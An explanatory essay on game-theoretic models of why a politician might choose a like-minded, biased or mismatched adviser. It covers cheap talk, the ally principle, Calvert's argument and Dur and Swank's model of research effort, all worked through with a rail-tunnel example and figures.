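# Why a politician may hire an adviser who does not share her views

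## What it means for a politician and an adviser to differ, and why a like-minded adviser seems best

Politicians have to decide on matters that they cannot investigate themselves, so they appoint cabinet members, senior officials, scientists and consultants to find things out and report back. Game theorists and political economists have modelled this relationship since the early 1980s. Most of them take the adviser as given and ask how far a politician can trust somebody whose aims differ from hers. A smaller group asks whom she should appoint, and the obvious answer is somebody who thinks as she does.

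Leaders do not always choose like-minded advisers. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, point to George W. Bush's administration, which included both Colin Powell, who opposed the Iraq War, and Donald Rumsfeld, who supported it. They also mention Barack Obama, a Democrat, who made the Republican Ray LaHood his Secretary of Transportation. Some appointments of this kind have little to do with advice (Obama wanted cooperation between the parties). But in some models, a politician who cares only about deciding well does better with an adviser who disagrees with her. This result is surprising because there is a good case for the like-minded adviser, which comes first here.

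### A minister and three experts

Suppose a transport minister has to decide on a rail tunnel. She can approve the full scheme for 10 billion euros, choose a smaller and cheaper version, or reject the project. She is inclined to build, but the right decision depends mostly on how much traffic the tunnel would attract, which she does not know. She can appoint one of three equally able experts to advise her. One largely shares her views on transport, another has argued for big rail projects all his career, and the third thinks most such projects waste money.

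The minister is the politician and the expert is her adviser; economists call them the principal and the agent. The minister would build if nobody advised her, so the rail enthusiast is a conformist adviser, biased in favour of what she would do anyway, and the sceptic is a contrarian. Most models assume that she knows each adviser's bias before she hires. This may not hold in practice because, as Migrow and colleagues note, elected leaders have to show their political views to win votes, while unelected advisers often keep theirs to themselves.

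The adviser has two jobs, investigating and reporting. Investigating takes effort, because he has to commission traffic counts, find old forecasts and rerun the cost estimates. The minister cannot see how hard he works, so if he finds nothing, she cannot tell whether he was idle or unlucky. When he reports, much depends on the kind of information he has.

Hard information is evidence that the adviser can withhold but cannot fake, because the politician can check it once he shows it to her. A traffic count with its raw data is hard. Soft information is a claim or recommendation that she cannot check, such as his professional judgement that the tunnel ought to be large. He can freely invent soft information, so she can believe it only as far as he has a reason to tell the truth. Hard information gives him less room to mislead her, but he can still keep quiet. In the model in *Opinions as Incentives*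 (Che and Kartik, 2009), an investigation sometimes turns up nothing, so she cannot tell an adviser who is hiding an awkward result from one who has no result.

She could also delegate, which means skipping the report and letting him take the decision, either freely or from a list of options she has approved. Migrow and colleagues quote Max Weber on an old worry about delegation, that rulers want to use what experts know without giving up power to them.

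### Values, beliefs and leanings

"Ideological mismatch" can mean any known difference between a politician and her adviser that makes them favour different decisions. People use the term for several kinds of difference, and evidence affects these in quite different ways.

The rail enthusiast may care more than the minister does about getting cars off the road. Even if both had a perfect traffic forecast, he would want a bigger tunnel than she would. Two people differ in preference in this sense when they would want different decisions even if both knew all the facts.

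The adviser may instead want exactly what the politician wants, a tunnel that fits the traffic, but expect more traffic than she does. Che and Kartik call this a difference of opinion. The two would agree if they knew how much traffic there would be. Game theorists usually rule out such differences by assuming that everyone starts from the same beliefs, so that people can disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Che and Kartik drop this assumption. In their model, the politician and the adviser each know what the other believes and still disagree, as people openly do about how serious global warming is or how best to protect against terrorism. They may start from different beliefs, just as they may start from different tastes, or they may interpret the same public news differently.

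The test is whether two people would still want different things if they both knew all the facts. For example, one official may want a carbon tax of 50 euros a tonne and another may want 150. If the second official expects faster warming, they have a difference of opinion, and a forecast they both trusted would settle it. But if he gives people born in 2150 the same weight as people alive today and his colleague gives them less, they would still disagree even if they trusted the same climate forecast.

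Many real disputes mix values and forecasts. Officials who disagree about a carbon tax often end up arguing about the discount rate, the rate at which they mark down future damage. One official may mark it down because he thinks later people count for less, which is a value. Another may do so because he expects later people to be richer and better able to bear the loss, which is a forecast of economic growth. They can agree on a rate for these different reasons, or disagree on it without knowing whether they differ over values or forecasts. Officials may also be tempted to present a value as a forecast. One who likes trains may say he expects heavy traffic, because that is easier to defend in a meeting.

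Nobody has the complete facts, so one cannot run the test, but one can watch what happens as evidence comes in. Suppose the minister's best guess is that the right tunnel costs 4 billion, the adviser's is 6 billion, and they are equally sure of themselves, with bell-shaped beliefs, as Che and Kartik assume. A study exactly as precise as their starting beliefs comes out at 5 billion. Each moves halfway towards it, she to 4.5 and he to 5.5, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 billion to 1 billion. A study nine times as precise would cut the gap to 0.2 billion. A difference of opinion therefore works like a bias that fades as the evidence improves, while a difference of preference stays the same size. The distinction also matters for effort, because an adviser who thinks the politician is mistaken expects evidence to move her towards his view, while one who merely wants something else does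 not.

The complete-facts test misses another kind of mismatch. Suppose that the minister can only build or not build, and that the tunnel will either pay its way or not. She would build if she thought the chance of success was at least 50 per cent, while a more cautious adviser would want at least 70 per cent. If they knew whether the tunnel would pay its way, they would agree on whether to build it. They disagree only when the chance of success is between 50 and 70 per cent, a range that Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, calls the disagreement interval. They differ there because he minds a useless tunnel more than she does, relative to a good tunnel that nobody builds.

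A person's cutoff and starting belief together make up what people ordinarily call his lean, and we can measure it by how strong the contrary evidence has to be before he changes his mind. By Bayes' rule, a person who starts at 60 per cent (odds of 3 to 2) and has a cutoff of 50 per cent (even odds) drops the tunnel on evidence that is more than 1.5 times as likely if the tunnel is bad as if it is good. If he starts at 90 per cent with the same cutoff, the evidence has to be more than nine times as likely. If he starts at 60 per cent but has a cutoff of 20 per cent, it has to be more than six times as likely.

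The last two people both strongly support the tunnel, one because of what he believes and the other because of what he cares about. They look much alike from outside, since both still support it after moderately bad news. A minister who hires by reputation usually knows only that a candidate is "a rail man", not which of these reasons explains his support.

### The ally principle

The ally principle is the claim that a politician does best by choosing the available agent whose views are closest to hers. A like-minded adviser has the same preferences and starting beliefs as she does. Given the same information, they would make the same decision, so he has no reason to mislead her or withhold what he knows.

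With two options the principle holds in a mild form. Xu shows that a principal who can either decide herself or let an agent with private information decide never does worse when the agent's preferences move closer to hers. To see how much a mismatch can matter, suppose that the adviser will find out the tunnel's chance of success, that every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, and that a tunnel with chance *q* is worth *q* − 0.5 to the minister. Without advice, her expected payoff is zero whether she builds or not. If she follows an adviser who shares her cutoff of 50 per cent, it is 0.125. If she follows the cautious adviser, who says yes only from 70 per cent, it is 0.105. She should still follow him, because when he says no the chance of success averages 35 per cent, which is below her own cutoff. The mismatch reduces the value of his advice by about a sixth.

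The politician loses little here because she needed only a yes or a no. She loses more when the adviser has to convey a quantity, such as how big the tunnel should be.

### Why a biased adviser can speak only in broad terms

The standard treatment is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Wolitzky's lectures, *Cheap Talk* (2024), trace the question back to Thomas Schelling, who noted in 1960 that talk that does not itself affect anyone's payoff works very differently when people share an interest than when their interests are opposed. Crawford and Sobel studied the cases in between.

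Let θ (theta) be the decision that the minister would take if she knew everything, on a scale from 0 (no tunnel) to 1 (the full 10 billion). Before she hears from the adviser, she considers every value equally likely. The adviser knows θ exactly. He sends her a message that she cannot check, and she then picks a decision *a*. Her loss is (*a* − θ)², so large errors are much worse for her than small ones. His loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is his bias, the amount by which his preferred decision exceeds θ whatever the facts are. If *b* = 0.1, he always wants to spend a billion more on the tunnel than she would if she knew θ.

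Suppose the politician takes her adviser at his word. If the right size is 4 billion, he wants 5, so he says 5. If she expects this and subtracts a billion from whatever he says, he says 6 so that she will still settle on 5. However she adjusts his figure, he has a reason to inflate it further, so no adjustment lets her reliably work out the right size.

They can still communicate if his messages are coarse enough. Any two decisions that his messages can bring about consist of a smaller and a larger tunnel. He is indifferent between them when his favourite, θ + *b*, lies halfway between them, so that the truth, θ, is *b* below halfway. If the truth is lower than that, he asks for the smaller tunnel, and if it is higher, he asks for the larger one. So when the minister hears a request for the smaller tunnel, she knows that the truth lies at least *b* below halfway, and she will not build anything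 above that point. The smaller tunnel must therefore be at least *b* below halfway, and the two tunnels must be at least 2*b* apart. With *b* = 0.1, there can be at most six different decisions on the whole scale, however many messages the adviser can send.

The adviser in effect tells her only which of a limited number of intervals on the scale contains the truth. Crawford and Sobel proved that all equilibria have this form. (An equilibrium is a pair of habits, his of speaking and hers of responding, that neither has a reason to change.) Some steps of their proof were faulty, and Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, gave a counterexample to those steps and a correct proof of the same theorem. The adviser can use any words to stand for the intervals. Dean (2017) remarks in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that the names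 of football teams would work just as well.

### How much the bias costs

To find the intervals, look at the boundary between two neighbours. When the minister hears that the truth lies in some interval, she picks the midpoint, which is her best guess. At the boundary the adviser has to be indifferent between the midpoint below and the midpoint above, so his favourite decision, the boundary plus *b*, has to lie halfway between them. If the lower interval has length *L* and the upper one has length *M*, the halfway point lies (*M* − *L*)/4 above the boundary. Setting this equal to *b* gives

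*M* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each interval is longer than the one before by four times the bias. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) derives the same recursion for an adviser and a decision maker who respond differently to earlier feedback.

With *N* intervals, of which the first has length *L*, the lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this has to equal 1. The first interval must have a positive length, so *N* intervals are possible only if

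2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

The largest whole number that satisfies this is the greatest number of intervals the adviser can credibly distinguish. Inside an interval of length *L* the minister's average squared error is *L*²/12, and the truth falls in that interval with probability *L*. Adding up *L*³/12 over all the intervals gives her expected loss:

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose with *N* equal intervals. The second is the extra loss because they are unequal.

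Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, work out the case *b* = 0.1. Two intervals are possible, with the cut at 0.3, but three are not, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 is 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1. In the tunnel example, the adviser can say "small" (up to 3 billion) or "large" (anything above). The politician builds for 1.5 billion if he says "small" and for 6.5 billion if he says "large". When the truth is exactly 3 billion, he wants her to build for 4 billion, which is halfway between 1.5 and 6.5, so he has no reason to move the cut. Her expected loss is 37/1200, or about 0.031.

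The table repeats this calculation for other biases. The last column converts the square root of the loss back into money, to give a rough idea of how far she typically misses.

| Bias *b* | Intervals | What the adviser can credibly tell her | Expected loss | Typical miss on the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | the exact value | 0 | none |
| 0.01 | 7 | intervals from 0.02 to 0.26 long | 0.003 | 0.6 billion |
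| 0.05 | 3 | below 0.13, up to 0.47, or above | 0.016 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.1 | 2 | below or above 0.3 | 0.031 | 1.8 billion |
| 0.2 | 2 | below or above 0.1 | 0.061 | 2.5 billion |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | nothing | 0.083 | 2.9 billion |

An adviser who wants to spend 2.5 billion more than the minister does, on a scheme of 10 billion, is no use to her, even though he knows the exact answer and they often agree about the broad direction. Up to that point, every increase in bias makes an adviser less useful. Beyond it, the ally principle gives her no reason to prefer one adviser to another, since an adviser with a bias of 0.3 is as useless as one with a bias of 0.9.

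Even a small bias causes a surprisingly large loss. For small *b* the loss is close to *b*/3, so it grows in proportion to the bias, whereas the loss from a slightly wrong decision grows with the square of the error. If the adviser with a bias of 0.01 could choose the tunnel himself, he would miss the politician's ideal by 0.1 billion. Because she has to rely on his word, she typically misses it by 0.6 billion. Most of the loss comes from his inability to convince her of what he knows rather than from the difference in what they want.

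The adviser suffers from this too. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses the fact that in any such equilibrium the adviser's expected loss equals the politician's plus *b*². At *b* = 0.1, his expected loss is 0.041. If he could bind himself to tell the truth, it would be only 0.01. He would gladly make that commitment before seeing the traffic figures, but once he had seen them he would want to break it.

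The intervals also differ in length, so the politician learns more when the adviser's report goes against his known inclination. If he likes large tunnels, "small" narrows the truth to a range of 3 billion, while "large" leaves a range of 7 billion.

The table is also based on the assumption that the two of them use as many intervals as they can, which they might not. There is always an equilibrium in which the adviser babbles and the minister ignores him, and neither can improve on it alone. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative equilibrium, which suits both sides best. Wolitzky describes a later argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that gives this some support. Everybody knows that the adviser wants more spending, so the minister should believe him if he admits that the right size is zero. An equilibrium therefore looks unstable if he would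 like to admit this but has no way to. At *b* = 0.1 the babbling equilibrium fails this test because, when the right size is zero, he wants 0.1 and she builds 0.5, so he would much rather admit the truth and get 0. The equilibrium with two intervals passes because saying "small" gets him 0.15, which is closer to what he wants than 0 is.

If they do coordinate in this way, the politician's expected payoff rises as the two sets of preferences become more similar. Crawford and Sobel show this for a wider class of preferences than the squared losses used here. Krishna and Morgan (2018) write in their encyclopaedia entry *Cheap Talk* that, as a general rule, the more biased a single expert is, the noisier the information he can credibly pass on.

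### How far the result depends on the set-up

The politician might keep her adviser but change how they communicate. Blume and colleagues let messages occasionally go astray, so that the politician hears something the adviser did not say. She then has to allow for the chance that a message meaning "very small" reached her by mistake, and she responds with a somewhat bigger tunnel than the message alone would justify. This is closer to what the adviser wanted, so he is more willing to send the message and can draw finer distinctions. At *b* = 0.1, with one message in 126 going astray, her loss falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200. Noise even makes some communication possible for biases between 0.25 and 0.5, where messages without noise convey nothing. Goltsman and colleagues find that above 0.5, even a neutral mediator or an arbitrator with binding powers cannot make any use of what the adviser knows.

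The gain in these results is less than 3 per cent at *b* = 0.1, while finding an adviser with half the bias would cut the loss almost in half. Delegation is a more serious alternative. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal prefers delegating the decision to asking for advice, as long as the conflict is not too large compared with her uncertainty. But an adviser who decides for himself misses her ideal by exactly his bias, so she would still want the bias to be small.

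The form of the question matters more than these repairs do. In Crawford and Sobel's model the truth can take any value on a continuous scale, so the adviser can always shade it a little. Wolitzky gives an example with only four possible truths: 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. An adviser with a bias of 3/16 still lies when the truth is 0, because honesty leaves him 3/16 away from what he wants and claiming 0.25 leaves him only 1/16 away. With a bias below 1/8, even the smallest lie would leave him further from what he wants than honesty does, so he tells the truth and the minister learns everything. If the tunnel comes in only a few standard sizes, then, she can hire an adviser whose views differ modestly from hers and still learn the truth.

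She may also want advice on a question where he has no stake in the answer. Wolitzky takes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. The buyer has no reason to believe him when he praises his goods in general, but she can believe him when he says which of the two is better. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and leaves both of them better off. An enthusiast who wants a tunnel whatever it costs can also give useful advice about which of two routes to take. "Closest to her views" should then mean closest on the question she will ask, which may not be the one that divides the parties.

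None of these changes gives the minister a reason to prefer the adviser who differs. They reduce the harm from the mismatch, sometimes to nothing, but she may as well appoint a like-minded expert of equal ability if she can find one. The same is true for differences of opinion and for hard information. Che and Kartik observe that if the adviser doesn't choose how much effort to make, the politician gains nothing from an adviser with another opinion. She strictly prefers a like-minded one unless the evidence settles the question completely, because an adviser who reads imperfect evidence differently will sometimes keep it from her.

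The condition about effort matters a great deal. In Crawford and Sobel's model the adviser knows θ before anyone asks him. He never has to pay for the traffic count, and he knows just as much whether or not he agrees with the minister. Once he has to work for his information, even the conclusions about reporting change. In Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), an adviser who has to work for his information passes on everything he has gathered, since he would not have gathered details that he was going to blur. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (2016), find that a politician's decisions can be more precise when she relies on a biased expert's advice than when she does her own research, even if the expert is no better at research than she is. And if an adviser's views affect how hard he looks, a like-minded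 expert may have less to tell her.

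## Why a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one

People who want ministers to get unbiased advice usually mean advice from a neutral expert, who would support the tunnel if the evidence were slightly favourable and oppose it if the evidence were slightly unfavourable. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, calls this the conventional wisdom about good advisers. It conflicts with the ally principle even if we ignore effort, because a minister who is inclined to build is not neutral, and neither is an adviser who shares her leanings.

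*The Value of Biased Information* (Calvert 1985) makes the classic argument against neutrality. It examines how a rational decision maker would use advice that takes time or money to get and is sometimes wrong. Social scientists had found that people tend to pick sources that agree with them, a habit called selective exposure. Some theories of limited rationality assumed such habits, but Calvert derived selective exposure from utility maximisation and an exact description of how knowledge and advice are imperfect. He concluded that, under certain reasonable circumstances, a rational person should prefer like-minded sources, even if their advice is no easier to get and she does not value agreement for its own sake.

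### Following a yes or a no

Advice is useful to a minister only if it can change what she does. Suppose she will go ahead with a building project if her adviser says yes and drop it if he says no. She has in effect delegated the decision to him, so she wants him to say yes whenever she would build if she could see the facts herself, and no otherwise. If she leans towards building, whether because of her preferences or her starting beliefs, she would build on weaker evidence than a neutral person would, so she wants an adviser who says yes on weaker evidence too. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) explains this reasoning with readers and newspapers, but it applies equally to ministers and advisers.

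Suppose the tunnel is worth 0.4 + *m* billion euros to the minister after costs, where *m* stands for everything she does not know. She considers every value of *m* from −1 to 1 equally likely. On average *m* is zero, so without advice she builds and expects to gain 0.4 billion euros. If she knew *m*, she would build only when it was above −0.4.

The adviser knows *m*, but he can only say yes or no. He says yes when *m* is above his own threshold, the point at which he starts to want the tunnel. As long as the politician follows his advice, he gets the decision he wants, so he has no reason to exaggerate, unlike the adviser who had to name a size for the tunnel. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) analyses a model of this form, which builds on Calvert's.

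The best the minister can hope for is 0.49. She would then build 70 per cent of the time, whenever the tunnel is worth between 0 and 1.4 billion, and gain 0.7 billion on average when she did. If the adviser's threshold differs from hers by *d*, he gives her the wrong answer when *m* falls between the two thresholds. This happens with probability *d*/2 and costs her *d*/2 on average, so her expected payoff is

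0.49 − *d*²/4,

provided that she does what he says. She will always act on a yes. She acts on a no only if the tunnel is then worth less than nothing to her on average.

| Adviser | Threshold | How often he says no | Average worth of the tunnel when he says no | Minister's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | −0.4 | 30% | −0.30 | 0.49 |
| Keener than she is | −0.6 | 20% | −0.40 | 0.48 |
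| Neutral | 0 | 50% | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Sceptic | 0.3 | 65% | +0.05 | 0.40 |

The minister's gain from an adviser is how often he warns against the tunnel multiplied by the average loss each warning prevents. The keener adviser rarely says no, but when he does, the tunnel would have lost 0.4 billion on average, so his advice saves her 0.08 billion overall. The neutral adviser says no half the time, but in two out of five of those cases the tunnel was worth building by her standards, so his advice saves her only 0.05 billion. The sceptic says no so readily that she still expects to gain from the tunnel after he advises against it, so she ignores him and gains nothing from his advice.

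Neutral advice becomes less useful as the minister's own leaning grows stronger. If the tunnel were worth 0.6 + *m* to her, its expected worth would still be 0.1 after the neutral adviser said no, so she would build anyway. A like-minded adviser, whose threshold would now be −0.6, would still raise her expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.64. Suen (2004) makes the same point about beliefs in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*. A person with a strong starting belief gains little from somebody who recommends the alternative on slight evidence. In *The Politics of Attention*, Hu and Li (2018) find similarly that voters for whom attention takes effort can rationally rely on congenial sources and look out for big, occasional surprises.

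### A biased adviser need not be a mismatched one

In the example, some biased advisers are more useful to the minister than a neutral one, but the like-minded adviser is still the most useful. An adviser is biased if his views differ from a neutral person's, and mismatched if they differ from the minister's. The like-minded adviser shares the minister's bias towards the tunnel, so he is biased but not mismatched, while the neutral adviser is unbiased but differs from her by 0.4.

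In the formula, an adviser's usefulness depends only on how far his threshold is from the minister's. The keener adviser is more useful than the neutral one because his threshold is 0.2 from hers instead of 0.4. An enthusiast with a threshold of −0.8 would also be 0.4 away, so he would be exactly as useful as the neutral adviser, at 0.45, and anyone keener would be less useful. An adviser with a threshold of −1 would approve every tunnel, so she would learn nothing from his advice.

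A no from the keenest adviser means the most, but the politician shouldn't hire him for that reason alone. She has to choose her adviser before she hears his advice, so she should also count the bad tunnels he will let through. The adviser with a threshold of −0.6 stays silent about those with *m* between −0.6 and −0.4, which are a third of all the tunnels she would regret.

Calvert's model does not seem to go further than this. Letterie and Swank report that in Calvert's paper, as in theirs, a policy maker who wants information should consult an adviser whose predisposition is close to hers. They add game theory, with an adviser who chooses what to say and a policy maker who allows for his motives, and they still rank advisers the same way. Calvert therefore gives a reason to reject neutrality but not the ally principle, and people who cite him in support of hiring an opponent have his argument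 backwards.

The case against neutrality depends on coarse advice. If the advisers could show the minister *m* itself, and always did, all four would be worth 0.49 to her, because she would apply her own threshold. A conscientious official could achieve nearly the same result with a yes or a no if she told him that she wants the tunnel unless *m* is below −0.4, and he advised her by that standard whatever he thought of the project. Many people probably have this kind of official in mind when they praise neutral advice, but in the example he counts as like-minded because he uses the minister's standard instead of his own. Calvert's argument applies to the expert who calls himself neutral and advises the minister by a neutral standard that she does not share.

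### Surprising warnings in foreign policy

Myers applied Calvert's reasoning to foreign policy decisions. A biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation alerts the leader to the harm a proposal would do before she acts on it. For example, if a defence minister who nearly always favours force advises against an air strike, the president has good reason to stop and think. Myers argues that a neutral adviser cannot give her this information, and that it matters especially to leaders who have to answer for foreign policy mistakes. Three historical decisions illustrate the impact of biased advice.

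The claim about neutral advisers is too strong as a general rule. In the tunnel example, the neutral adviser's no changes the minister's mind, and it becomes useless only when she leans more strongly towards building. Accountability makes warnings more valuable in general, but in this example it does not strengthen the case for getting them from a biased adviser. Suppose voters punish the minister for bad tunnels, so every loss counts double for her. Building without advice is then worth only 0.31. The keener adviser raises this to 0.47 and the neutral one to 0.45, so both are worth much more to her than before. But the gap between them narrows from 0.03 to 0.02, because a minister who fears mistakes takes even a weak warning seriously. The sceptic also becomes useful, because she now listens when he says no.

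Three cases can show that the mechanism is possible and that leaders sometimes treat advice this way, but hardly that a biased adviser is better than a neutral one. The model covers an adviser's whole record, including the times he says yes, while historians are much more likely to notice a hawk who opposed a war than one who supported it. Comparing the two kinds of adviser also requires knowing what a neutral adviser would have said and whether the leader would have ignored it. Even a leader who changes course after a surprising warning may do so because the adviser argued well or because events had already shaken her confidence. A stronger test would start with a list of decisions chosen without regard to how they turned out, record each adviser's known leaning beforehand, and count failures to warn as well as warnings.

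### Telling useful advice from comfortable advice

In the example, a minister with a like-minded adviser hears yes seven times out of ten. A minister who enjoys agreement would hire the same person and hear the same thing. Any leader surrounded by flatterers could therefore use Calvert's argument to defend her choice of advisers, and whom she hires won't show whether that defense is true.

Gentzkow and colleagues distinguish filtering, where a source has to omit details or reduce the facts to a verdict, from distortion, where it reports the opposite of what it found or hides it needlessly. A rational user may want her source to filter as she would, but she never wants distortion. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the tunnel will pay its way, and the adviser's study is right 80 per cent of the time. In 100 such cases, the study would be unfavourable and correct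 in 24, and unfavourable and wrong in 14. If the adviser reported every unfavourable study as favourable, he would spare her 14 mistakes and cause 24. She would accept this only if being told that she was right was worth more to her than ten percentage points of accuracy.

A minister's reaction when a friendly adviser unexpectedly opposes her plan also suggests why she hired him. In Calvert's argument, such an adviser is useful because of the rare occasions when he says no, so a minister who hired him for information should take those occasions very seriously. If she argues with him, asks for another opinion or replaces him, she probably hired him for another reason.

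*Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (2018) models somebody who keeps learning before she acts. She should use sources biased towards her belief when the belief is extreme, and sources biased against it when the belief is moderate. Somebody who wanted only comfort would have no reason to switch, so whether a politician switches can help show why she chose a friendly source.

Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, tested a simpler version on 201 people in the United States. Participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn in which six or eight of the ten balls were blue. Before guessing, they had to consult either a Blue or a Red expert. Informed experts told the truth and uninformed ones named their own colour. When half of each kind were uninformed, the better choice was Blue, the expert biased towards what participants already believed. They chose Blue in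 66 per cent of decisions with six blue balls and 70 per cent with eight. The experimenters then made Red more reliable, so that 30 per cent of Red experts and 70 per cent of Blue experts were uninformed. Red was now the better choice with six blue balls. With eight, Blue was still better, because a rational person would guess right 86 per cent of the time after consulting Blue and 80 per cent after consulting Red, the same as with no advice. Participants chose Blue only 24 per cent of the time in both cases.

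Most participants went to the opposing expert once he was more reliable, so they were not stubbornly seeking agreement. But they hardly considered how strong their own starting belief was, as Calvert's logic requires. They also undervalued surprising reports, often failing to act when the Blue expert said red, even though he was then certainly right. Calvert's argument relies on people giving such a report its full weight. Participants had no pride at stake in the colour of a ball, so we can learn little from the experiment about how much comfort matters to a minister who has promised a tunnel.

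Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *How do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, varied the kind of bias, which changed which expert was best. In some problems a biased source could send a false signal, and in others it could stay silent. When the bias is of the second kind, an adviser who disagrees with the minister can be more useful than one who agrees. Suppose again that the tunnel has a 70 per cent chance of paying its way. A sceptic produces proof of failure in 80 per cent of the cases where the tunnel would fail, but proof of success in only 20 per cent of the cases where it would succeed. For an enthusiast the figures are reversed. If the minister builds unless the sceptic proves the tunnel would fail, she decides correctly 94 per cent of the time. The best she can do with the enthusiast is 86 per cent.

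Many participants in the study by Charness and colleagues chose the source that leaned their way even when the other was better, and a smaller number made the opposite mistake. According to a summary for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar*, they seem to have followed these rules deliberately and thought them sound, which suggests that they misjudged how informative a biased source is. So a minister who always consults her friends may be getting a hard probability problem wrong, rather than choosing rationally or seeking comfort.

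Timing helps to separate these motives. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* presents an argument that people should avoid one-sided searches only before they choose, when such a search could still spoil the choice. Under Calvert's argument, a rational minister may consult a friend before she decides, but his approval cannot improve the decision once she has signed the contracts. If she keeps asking for it, she wants reassurance, or perhaps something to show the public.

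A minister who passes all these tests may still become more certain than she should be. Suen points out that if people prefer like-minded advisers who give coarse advice, that advice will tend to reinforce their existing beliefs. Two ministers with opposite beliefs can consult their own advisers about the same traffic figures, hear opposite recommendations and end up disagreeing more, although each chose her adviser sensibly. If further information takes too much time or money to get, they may never find out which of them was wrong.

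## Advisers with weaker leanings investigate more

The advisers compared so far mostly knew the facts already. Suppose instead that nobody knows yet whether the tunnel will cover its costs, and that the adviser can find out for certain by studying it for several months. If he doesn't, he will recommend whatever he already thinks best. An adviser who is 95 per cent sure of his view has only a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so he has little to gain from the research. An undecided adviser has more reason to do it, because he would otherwise be wrong half the time.

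Suppose an adviser's payoff is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and the effort of doing research reduces it by 0.3. The minister is 80 per cent sure that the tunnel will pay. An adviser who is equally sure would gain only 0.2 by finding out, so he skips the research and tells her to build. She is right 80 per cent of the time, as she would have been without him. An adviser who starts out between 30 and 70 per cent sure does the research, and she is then always right. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, use a similar example to show that a politician can do no better than hire the most undecided expert if research settles the question.

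The undecided adviser's different starting belief does not hurt the minister here, because everyone who knows the truth agrees on what to do. Most research is less conclusive. The adviser's leaning then affects both how hard he works and what he recommends, and the politician has to weigh one effect against the other.

### How hard an adviser works

*Producing and Manipulating Information* (Dur and Swank 2001), a working paper published in a journal in 2005, was the first paper discussed here to work out this trade-off. Dur and Swank had noticed that Dutch policy makers often appoint well-known former politicians to direct the research of public agencies that advise the government. The Netherlands had more than 200 such agencies, and private consultants played a much smaller part. This reliance on former politicians is puzzling if a politician wants advisers without an agenda, since former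 politicians usually have a stake in the decision and consultants do not.

In their model, the politician either builds or does not build. Building is worth *p* + μ to her, where *p* is what she expects it to be worth and μ (mu) is the part she doesn't know, like *m* in the earlier example. It is worth *a* + μ to the adviser. Not building is worth nothing to either of them. *a* and *p* differ because the adviser and the politician have different preferences, which Dur and Swank attribute to values or ideology. Because μ is zero on average, an adviser with a positive *a* leans towards building, and one with *a* = 0 is undecided.

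The adviser researches the tunnel and arrives at a finding, *x*. With probability π the finding is real, meaning that *x* equals μ. Otherwise *x* is noise, a random number unrelated to the tunnel, and the adviser cannot tell which he has. He can raise π by working harder, at a cost *c*(π) that rises ever more steeply. The politician sees neither his effort nor his finding. She hears only a yes or a no, which she cannot check, so the information is soft.

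Given a finding *x*, the adviser's best estimate of μ is π*x*, since *x* is right with probability π and otherwise tells him nothing. He therefore recommends building if *a* + π*x* is above zero, which means that *x* has to be above a cutoff of

−*a*/π.

The less reliable his research is, the worse a finding has to be before it changes his mind. For example, if *a* is 0.1 and π is 0.5, he would reject a tunnel if he knew its μ was below −0.1, but he rejects it on his own research only when *x* is below −0.2.

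Before he starts work, his expected payoff is

*a* × Pr(*x* > −*a*/π) + π × *G* − *c*(π),

where *G* is the integral of μ*f*(μ) from the cutoff upwards and *f* is the density of μ. In words, *G* adds up all the values of μ above the cutoff, each weighted by how likely it is. He works until a little more reliability is worth exactly what it costs him. A small shift in the cutoff makes no difference to him, because he is indifferent about tunnels at the cutoff, so this condition is simply

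*G* = *c*′(π),

where *c*′ is the slope of the cost.

*G* is largest when the cutoff is zero, because it then includes every positive value of μ and no negative ones. Only an adviser with *a* = 0 has a cutoff of zero, so he works hardest. Effort falls as an adviser leans further in either direction. An adviser who leans towards building will say yes after most findings, real or not, so he gains less from making sure they are real.

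### Why the best adviser leans less than the politician

The politician's payoff looks like the adviser's, with *p* in place of *a* and without the cost of effort:

*p* × Pr(*x* > −*a*/π) + π × *G*.

She does not choose the cutoff or π directly, but she influences both when she chooses *a*. Suppose she swaps her adviser for one who leans slightly more towards building. Her payoff changes at the rate

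*f* × *s* × (*p* − *a*) + *c*′(π) × (change in π),

where *f* is the density at the cutoff and *s* is the speed at which the cutoff falls as *a* rises, which is always positive. The part with (*p* − *a*) is the effect on bias. It is positive as long as the adviser leans less towards building than she does. The part with *c*′(π) is the effect on effort, which is positive when *a* is below zero and negative when *a* is above zero.

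Suppose a politician leans towards building, so that *p* is positive. If the adviser is at least as keen as she is, a less keen one would work harder and be no more biased from her point of view, so she gains by choosing a lower *a*. If the adviser is undecided or leans against the tunnel, a slightly keener one would be less biased and work at least as hard, so she gains by choosing a higher *a*. The best adviser therefore has an *a* strictly between 0 and *p*. The same argument applies in reverse to a politician who leans against building, so only an undecided politician should hire an adviser whose leaning matches her own.

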